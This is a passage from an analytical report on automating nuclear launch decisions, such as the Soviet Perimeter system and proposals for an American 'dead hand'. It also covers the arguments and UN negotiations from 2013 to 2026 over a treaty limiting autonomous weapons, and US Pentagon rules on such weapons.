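Most of these accounts leave the last step to a person, but they differ on the details. A 2009 blog post on Daily Kos describes three or four officers in the bunker, and a version without a crew that Soviet planners drew up but abandoned as too risky. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 *Wired* article, mentions a single man with a launch button. RAND calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership, a description that fits both a machine that acts alone and one that hands authority to a junior officer.

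Outsiders know this mainly from people who worked on Soviet forces and talked about it later. In a 1995 interview made public in 2009, Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described Dead Hand as one of two ways to trigger the command missiles, according to Rijmenants (2010). Podvig (2025) finds that the record of Soviet nuclear accidents is similarly weak, with almost no documents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

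Even less is public about Perimeter today. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Neither statement shows whether a crew still makes the final decision. Some media reports claim that Perimeter now uses AI, but that is much less certain than the system's existence.

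Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait out an alarm like the one Petrov received, knowing that their forces would retaliate even if the alarm was real and the leaders were killed. This is the best argument for any kind of dead hand, but it depends on the system waiting until it detects explosions, which are much harder to misread than a flash on a satellite image.

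Still, RAND treats a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia could start. An accident with one of Russia's own warheads, or a terrorist bomb in Moscow, might cause an explosion and cut the links to the General Staff at the same time. The bunker crew would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war without being able to reach anyone who could tell them what had happened.

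### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology worried more about a president having too little time to respond to an attack than about a president being killed. They point out that Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine missiles to about 15. They feared that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. New Russian weapons were also harder to detect, so a president might have no time to decide before an attack disabled the American command system.

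They considered three remedies that didn't rely on AI. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place weapons close to its enemies, so that they had equally little time to respond and might prefer to negotiate. Their fourth option was for the president to approve a set of responses in advance and leave an AI system to detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and order it. They proposed this tentatively, calling AI "no panacea", and cared more about getting Washington to face the problem than about which option it chose.

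Their system would have to act on weaker evidence than Perimeter did. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, but a machine meant to respond within a missile's six-minute flight must act on the warning. In the previous section's example, only about 1 percent of the alarms from even a very good sensor were real.

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after the election, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president which response came closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different design would have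 to produce the same assessment each time, and a person would step in if they didn't.

Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI the authority to decide, since the president has already decided. But the president would only have chosen how to respond to a certain kind of attack. The software would decide whether such an attack was under way, and the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 cast doubt on whether warning systems can do that reliably. In automatic mode, the decision would be delegated to the software, because it could act without human approval. Lin wrote in 2025, after both articles had appeared, that no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Either he didn't consider this proposal serious or he accepted Lowther and McGiffin's description of it.

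Manual mode and the rehearsal are easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision without ever having practised it. A president who had thought about it calmly beforehand would probably choose better under pressure, but rehearsing the decision doesn't require AI.

O'Brien replied to the 2019 article a few weeks after it appeared. He argued that the new Russian weapons hardly change how much time a president has:

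- The Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance. Its target is hard to predict, but a president would probably know how many were coming.
- The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can attack ports and coastal cities, but cannot get anywhere near the command headquarters in Nebraska.
- Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but Soviet submarines could have carried out such an attack during the Cold War.

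Sources disagree somewhat about glide vehicles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees that they aren't much faster than ballistic missiles, but warns that they can manoeuvre around sensors and get closer undetected, leaving less than ten minutes' warning. Both views may be partly right. Satellites should detect the rocket that launches the vehicle, but ground radars may not pick up the vehicle until much later. The president would then have less time to confirm the attack with a second kind of sensor, and an automatic system would lose the same confirmation.

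O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the data in a real crisis, because an enemy would feed false information to American sensors beforehand and attack the satellites and communication links once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin later added a requirement that several algorithms agree, which creates another problem. If damaged sensors make the algorithms disagree, the decision goes back to a person who may have six minutes to decide or may be dead. An enemy could try to cause this disagreement. If the designers relax the requirement to prevent this, a false alarm can more easily start a war.

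Other measures could make sure that somebody can retaliate and still keep a person involved in the decision. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give the president hours instead of minutes. Submarine commanders could also carry sealed instructions, as British ones do, to open if their government has been destroyed.

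American officials had a similar argument about speed in the 1970s, when they considered launching their missiles during an attack, before incoming warheads could destroy them. The Defense Department supported the option as a way to strengthen deterrence. A critique from within the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), argued that although a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, policy should not force him to. That is probably the best answer to Lowther and McGiffin too. If a president has too little time, the government can make its forces and leaders better able to survive an attack, so that nobody has to decide so fast.

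### Threats that nobody can take back

Automation might also make a nuclear threat more believable. Suppose a country invades its neighbour and threatens to use nuclear weapons against anyone who intervenes. If the states considering intervention also have nuclear weapons, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, so they may suspect a bluff. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

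An automatic launch system would be a way for a country to give up its ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined such a device as a "little black box", according to an essay in War on the Rocks. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the nerve of the person who made the threat. A computer takes the risk of retaliation into account only if somebody programs it to.

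In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether people respond to threats in this way. In the main experiment, 800 British citizens read in September 2023 about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that he had handed it to an AI system, which would launch if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders.

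Respondents who read about the automatic system estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line to be more than 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. More of them also strongly opposed crossing it, at 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent in the other group. However, 42 to 47 percent still supported NATO action.

In February 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but left out the sentences on whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. In October 2024, they ran it with 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom saw both versions in random order.

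| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the automatic threat seem more credible? | Yes, by over 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% expected a strike either way |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

The MPs' results are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from the automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a computer was in charge. Another possible explanation is the study's design, since someone who sees both versions knows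 what the researchers are comparing and may feel that the answers ought to differ.

In a shorter article published in August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This fairly summarizes the experiment with 800 citizens, but no single effect appeared in all three samples. In their full paper, they conclude more cautiously that automation may give a state some advantage in a crisis, and that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest the incentive to automate is limited. They emphatically don't recommend automation, because they think it would raise the risk of nuclear war.

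The experiments measured how likely people thought an accident was, not how often such a system would fail. They also removed any doubt about whether the machine is on, which would matter in a real crisis. Putin could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a switch to stop it, and the threat would be weaker if NATO suspected this. Having no switch would make the threat more convincing, but then nobody could stop the machine if a sensor wrongly registered a training flight as an attack.

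Even without false alarms, a more effective threat can cause more nuclear strikes. In 100 hypothetical crises, a leader makes a nuclear threat. The other side resists in 50 of them, and the leader, who is mostly bluffing, carries out the threat in 5. If a machine instead carries out the threat every time the other side resists, and the other side, unsure whether the machine is on, still resists in 41 crises, there are 41 nuclear strikes instead of 5. To bring the number back to 5, the other side would have to yield in 95 of the 100 crises. Nothing in the experiments suggests an effect near that size.

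A reckless leader might still accept those odds. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Perimeter was defensive, since it could only respond to an attack on the Soviet Union, whereas a state could use automation to protect a conquest. They want governments to prepare for an adversary that tries this. A secret system would be useless for protecting a conquest, because a threat only works on people who know about it.

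### Would leaders ever give the decision away?

The AI Frontiers commentary dismisses most of these fears. It argues that political leaders would never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed it would face public outrage. Autocrats would be even less willing, since they dislike sharing power. China, for example, reserves nuclear launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. Armies also have little need for AI in a nuclear war, because they use it in conventional wars to find thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners chose long before. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's army found none for nuclear decisions.

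This is convincing under ordinary conditions. Public requests for proposals wouldn't reveal a secret project, but the political argument doesn't depend on them, and it fits the report that Soviet planners rejected an uncrewed version of Perimeter.

The argument that vanity would stop leaders from handing over the launch decision is less convincing for a leader who expects to die. Soviet leaders arranged for whichever officers were in the bunker to make the decision, because otherwise nobody might have been left to make it. A leader who thinks the bunker might not survive either would have to choose between a machine and no retaliation. Vanity would do little to stop that leader from choosing the machine, and Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode even appeals to vanity, since the machine would carry out the president's own plan.

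The claim that leaders wouldn't simply follow AI advice is weaker still, and the same commentary contains some of the evidence against it. It describes how people under time pressure "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and notes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. If software drafts the first option a president sees, it can influence the decision even if no one has delegated that decision to it.

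Lin notes that automating every step from the sensors to the recommendation would still technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that decision-support systems can create new paths to nuclear escalation, and that the main international efforts on military AI don't adequately address them.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre before he retired, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI must never "supplant human judgment" in authorising or executing a launch. This is a stricter standard than only requiring a person to sign the order.

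## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

No government openly proposes to let a computer launch nuclear missiles, but several are building conventional weapons that choose their own targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that want a legally binding agreement to regulate these weapons. Supporters usually offer four arguments together, but the arguments justify different rules, and not all of them would hold if machines became more accurate than soldiers.

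### Dignity

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made the moral case in a joint statement in August 2026. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*

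On this view, anyone who kills a person owes it to the victim to first recognise them as a human being, consider whether the death is justified, and be able to hold back. A program that matches a heat pattern to a stored description does none of this. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who took the issue to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, argued that autonomous weapons treat their victims as objects.

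An artillery shell cannot consider its victims either, and the gunner may be ten miles away. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that someone who orders shelling has decided that the people in a particular trench may be killed now. A commander who releases a drone over a district has decided only that it may kill anyone who fits a description. The difference is real but one of degree, because a drone released over the same trench for two minutes is not very different from the shell.

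The argument supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. Someone could accept it and still think that saving enough civilians would outweigh it. It also seems to support a broader ban than most campaigners ask for, because a drone that hunts tanks kills their crews without considering them as people. Anyone who would ban weapons that target people but only restrict weapons that target tanks needs a further reason.

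### Accountability

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry and kills the people inside. A soldier who had knowingly shot at the ambulance could stand trial. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and in this case the commander wanted to destroy lorries, the operator only launched the drone, and the programmer finished work years earlier. A court can't punish the drone. The state still bears responsibility, but perhaps no individual does. The UN human rights office raised accountability among its concerns before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)

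Greater accuracy would make mistaken attacks rarer but each one harder to blame on anyone. A commander who uses a drone that misidentifies one vehicle in five is plainly reckless. If the drone misidentifies one in 10,000, the commander can reasonably say that nobody could have foreseen this mistake. So the argument still holds if accuracy improves, though it matters less because there are fewer victims.

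When an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, it can be hard to say who is responsible. This is a weak argument for a ban, because ordinary guided missiles also malfunction and the law accepts that some deaths are accidents, but it is a better argument for rules that assign responsibility in advance. The rules could require an army to name a commander who answers for each use of the weapon and to record what the sensors detected, so that investigators can work out why it attacked.

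### Humanitarian law

A weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and law, defines this as the set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force. The Harpy's profile is a type of radar signal, and a tank-hunting drone's might be a shape and a temperature.

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that a weapon's target profile does not contain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians, but looks the same throughout. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but may look much like one who is still fighting. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because the military advantage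 of destroying a tank depends on what is happening in the battle.

Soldiers get these judgements wrong too, but the treaty's supporters argue more specifically that people who use autonomous weapons may lack the facts they need to judge at all. According to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". A commander without that information can hardly weigh the expected harm to civilians.

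This argument depends more on the state of technology than the other three. Better recognition of tanks would not be enough to overcome it, but most of it would no longer apply if a program could recognise surrender, follow the course of the battle and judge both more reliably than soldiers do. The legal duty to take precautions might then favour using the machine. For now, the argument supports limiting autonomous weapons to targets, places and times for which a simple profile is good enough.

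### Proliferation

The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter feared that cheap autonomous weapons would reach terrorists and dictators. The ICRC now warns that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people. It also warns that police could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Anews reports that the UN human rights office expects autonomous weapons to become more accessible to criminal organisations unless states prohibit them.

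The main fear about mass killing is that autonomous weapons would let very few people carry it out. Ukraine uses three to six people per small drone, so a thousand simultaneous strikes would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, any of whom could refuse, warn the victims or later testify. If the drones found their own victims, a few dozen people might be able to launch them all, and a ruler would no longer have to rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

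Accuracy makes this danger worse, because an assassin would prefer a drone that reliably recognises one politician's face. This is an argument for banning making and selling such weapons, since murderers won't obey a rule about using them. A treaty could stop arms manufacturers from making them by the hundred thousand, but it couldn't stop a gang from building a drone out of hobby parts. It would therefore probably do more to limit the size of a massacre than to prevent a single killing.

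### What the two-tier proposal would ban and limit

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty with two tiers, one that bans some autonomous weapons and one that restricts the rest.

The first tier would ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control. The ICRC calls these "unpredictable", while Stop Killer Robots objects to weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The first tier would also ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The wording also covers any system whose target profile represents people.

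For everything else, the ICRC has proposed these limits since 2021:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus or bridge that becomes a lawful target because of how an army uses it would be off limits.
- Area, duration and scale: small enough for a person to judge the effects of a particular attack.
- Situation: for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
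- Supervision: a person must be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC treats tanks differently from people because a tank is very likely still a lawful target when the weapon reaches it, whereas a soldier may have surrendered. This legal reason doesn't answer the objection about the dignity of the crew.

The limits on area and situation have more effect than they might seem to. Suppose a program recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for a tank, and there are enough drones to attack everything it identifies as a tank.

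| Search area | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty front line | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.1 on average |
| Small town | 20 | 1,000 | 19 | 10 |
| City | 20 | 5,000 | 19 | 50 |

With the same software, almost every attack on the front line hits a tank, while nearly three quarters of those in the city hit civilian vehicles. A longer search has a similar effect, because more vehicles drive past. A commander therefore can't judge whether the weapon is safe to use from a test of the software alone.

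A strike in Ukraine shows how the two tiers would work. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then selected a target, believed to be the propane tanks. The table compares the strike with a hypothetical use of the same drone, on the assumption that this account is correct.

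| Proposed rule | The strike as reported | The drone retrained to find army tanks and sent over an empty front line |
|---|---|---|
| Does not target people | Complies, since the software selected an object | Complies, although the tanks have crews |
| Predictable effects | Unclear without knowing how the software chooses | Complies if realistic tests show what it attacks |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Breaks the rule | Complies |
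| Limited area and duration | Probably complies | Complies if the commander sets both |
| No civilians present | Breaks the rule | Complies |
| A person can intervene | Unclear | Complies only while the radio link works |

The limits on targets and situations would have covered the strike, but the ban on targeting people would not have, even though the strike killed three people. Existing law already forbids an attack on a civilian petrol station, but a commander can claim that the station was supplying the army. A rule allowing only targets that are military by nature would leave much less to argue about.

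The proposal would limit armies most in the case in the last row. Jamming is a major reason to make drones autonomous, but under a strict reading of the supervision rule, a drone would have to stop attacking once jamming cut off its human supervisor.

### The talks from 2013 to 2025

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally until 2016, when the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group is open to all parties, and its members are mostly diplomats and officials.

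Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) notes that the Group of Governmental Experts was supposed to prepare a report for the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in December 2021, but its members couldn't agree on one. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that states had to either open negotiations on a protocol or leave the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. States did neither, and the conference instead promised to "intensify" the work. In its closing statement, the ICRC (2021) described the decisions as "missed opportunities".

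In 2023 the parties gave the group a more concrete task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration. The vague wording allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help write text that might become one.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained. The resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025.

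In autumn 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution with 156 votes in favour. It called on the CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), but it didn't start negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The 166 votes in 2024 were cast in the full Assembly, so the committee's 156 don't show that support had fallen.

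### The text of September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Much of the argument was about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

Even the word "lethal" was contentious. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a women's disarmament programme that follows the talks, one objection was that killing is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it. An autonomous weapon may also wreck a radar without hurting anyone. In den Bosch kept the word and tried to define it, but later deleted the definition.

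Participants also disagreed about whether the definition should require a weapon to "identify" its target as well as select and engage it. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some thought this would narrow the definition. A state might claim that its weapon did not qualify because a person had described the target beforehand. The draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) addressed this problem by covering a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person had set the target's parameters.

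The version that states adopted in September 2026 uses the words "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained before the adoption that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. So an Altius would seem to count even if its operator never switched on its full autonomy.

He also recorded an understanding about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that soldiers have identified. Their use seems to fall outside the definition, as it does outside the Pentagon's strictest category. The definition does cover a weapon that may attack anything in a class, such as all tanks. Russia could use this distinction to claim that the operators who directed the drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a specific group of targets, and that the software only picked one of them.

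States also changed the paragraph on human control. The July draft required "human judgement and control", with four practical measures, and the ICRC wanted to keep all of that detail. During the final session, states changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", which makes it less obvious that a human must exercise the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because its delegate thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Neither version contains the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control".

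The United States had wanted flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" of a weapon at every phase of its use.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared from the text after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes:

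- the reference to ethical considerations, which the dignity argument needed;
- traceability, which would have helped investigators find out who was responsible for an attack;
- references to design and development, which would have mattered for proliferation;
- predictability, reliability and explainability.

The text reflects the humanitarian-law argument more than the others. It still restricts systems that cannot comply with that law, and in den Bosch said it requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But the July draft already lacked a ban on targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature.

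Without the references to design and development, the text limits almost nothing except use. Turkey went further and stated that nothing in the text should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". That wording protects weapons developers as much as AI researchers.

The group adopted the non-binding text by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th, after in den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction for meeting a deadline. By then 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch notes that 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties.

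### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. Austria had warned at a preparatory meeting in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

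ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will work on an instrument for two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The conference's Swiss president confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The article does name the United States and Russia as opponents of a legally binding agreement. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Turkey had said that the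 group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted one. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, while the expert group may spend two years on a text that ends up as voluntary guidance. The new mandate still goes slightly further than the old one, because the group now has to produce an instrument instead of elements for one.

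Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and reminded governments that 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had called for negotiations the month before.

Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate, a treaty would have left out much of the AI that armies use. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in the report carried by Gulf News, that the agenda was "very narrow" because it excluded software that generates targets for people to approve.

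### A treaty without the objectors

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party can block a decision that all the others support. Just Security explains that every state in the expert group must agree to any language in the final report. The rule gives the most reluctant governments great power over the text, but it also means that states with large armies have accepted whatever is adopted.

Opponents of a treaty have a reason not to block everything, because if the Geneva talks collapsed, supporters would have a better case for moving them to a forum without a veto. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026), an analysis on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, suggested before the September session that Israel, Russia and the United States might share an interest in an agreed set of elements. Russia said in September that discussing the matter in other forums would be counterproductive.

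The convention offers a partial way around the consensus rule. Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65, so the 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they all backed a conference. Some might not, since supporting negotiations in general is easier than calling a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. The opponents could also demand that the conference decide by consensus.

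Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states have done twice when its parties failed to agree on a ban. In 1996 the CCW parties adopted restrictions on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. They finished it in under a year, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then started a similar process, which produced a treaty banning these weapons in 2008.

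The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that the treaties still influenced countries outside them, because arms makers lost customers and the weapons gained a bad reputation. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the Gulf War of 1991, although it had started to cut back before the Mine Ban Treaty existed. The effect has been weaker under threat of invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia.

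A treaty without the main military powers would face the same pressure from the start, because some of its likely members border Russia and others buy drones from the United States. It could include the ban on targeting people that the CCW text lacks, but at first it would mostly bind states that had no plans to build autonomous weapons.

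## The case against new limits on autonomous weapons

The governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva argue that the law of war already forbids what ought to be forbidden, and that further limits could lead to soldiers' deaths or defeat in a war. They and their supporters rely on claims about how soldiers behave, how jamming works and how fast missiles fly, and some of these claims are much better supported than others.

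### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a drone over a crowded market when it can't tell soldiers from civilians breaks the rule of distinction, just as he would by shelling the market. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal before they adopt it.

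Opponents conclude that a treaty banning only what is already illegal would add nothing, while a broader one would take lawful weapons away from armies, perhaps including some that would kill fewer civilians than the artillery they replaced.

The first half of this argument is weak. The rule of proportionality requires a commander to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search a district or how large the district may be. Two honest commanders could set very different limits, so a clear rule would be useful even if it made nothing newly illegal. The second half is stronger. The Red Cross's proposal would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a bridge that enemy tanks are crossing, which is often a lawful target today. Supporters of a treaty have to accept this disadvantage, but they can reply that it is small, because the commander could still attack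 the bridge with a weapon that a person aims.

A harder problem for opponents of new limits is that their case depends on how well states review their own weapons, which they do mostly in secret.

### How the United States limits itself

The United States has published its rules in unusual detail. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

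The semi-autonomous class is broad. It covers weapons whose targets an operator has selected, but such a weapon may still track the target, determine when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, as long as the crew follows procedures that make it likely only the selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

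The directive exempts four groups of weapons from its senior review: supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles; semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels and fire only at objects; and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming. It doesn't cover mines or autonomous cyber weapons at all.

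In the review before development, officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they verify that operators understand the weapon and can switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unwanted.

Both reviews depend on the standard "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary defines "failure" and "operating state" but not "appropriate". American officials have defended the omission by saying no single level suits every weapon, which is reasonable, since a gun shooting down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But it leaves the standard without a fixed minimum. When the 2023 version came out, a Pentagon official said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

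Outsiders have found the reviews hard to assess. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The United States may have developed no autonomous weapons outside the exempt groups, or officials may have interpreted the exemptions broadly.

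The rules may also have changed since. President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version was publicly known by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary in a letter a week after the order that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

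Members of Congress have tried to turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require a way to stop each weapon and a record of how it selected its targets, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

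Directive 3000.09 shows that a state can set itself serious rules without a treaty. But it does little to reassure anyone else, because the deputy secretary can waive the review and a president can order a new text within three months. There are also too few people to apply the rules. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds. KJZZ reports that the division that helps teach officials about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A treaty wouldn't fix these shortages by itself, since the same offices would have to carry it out.

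### Machines that feel no fear or anger

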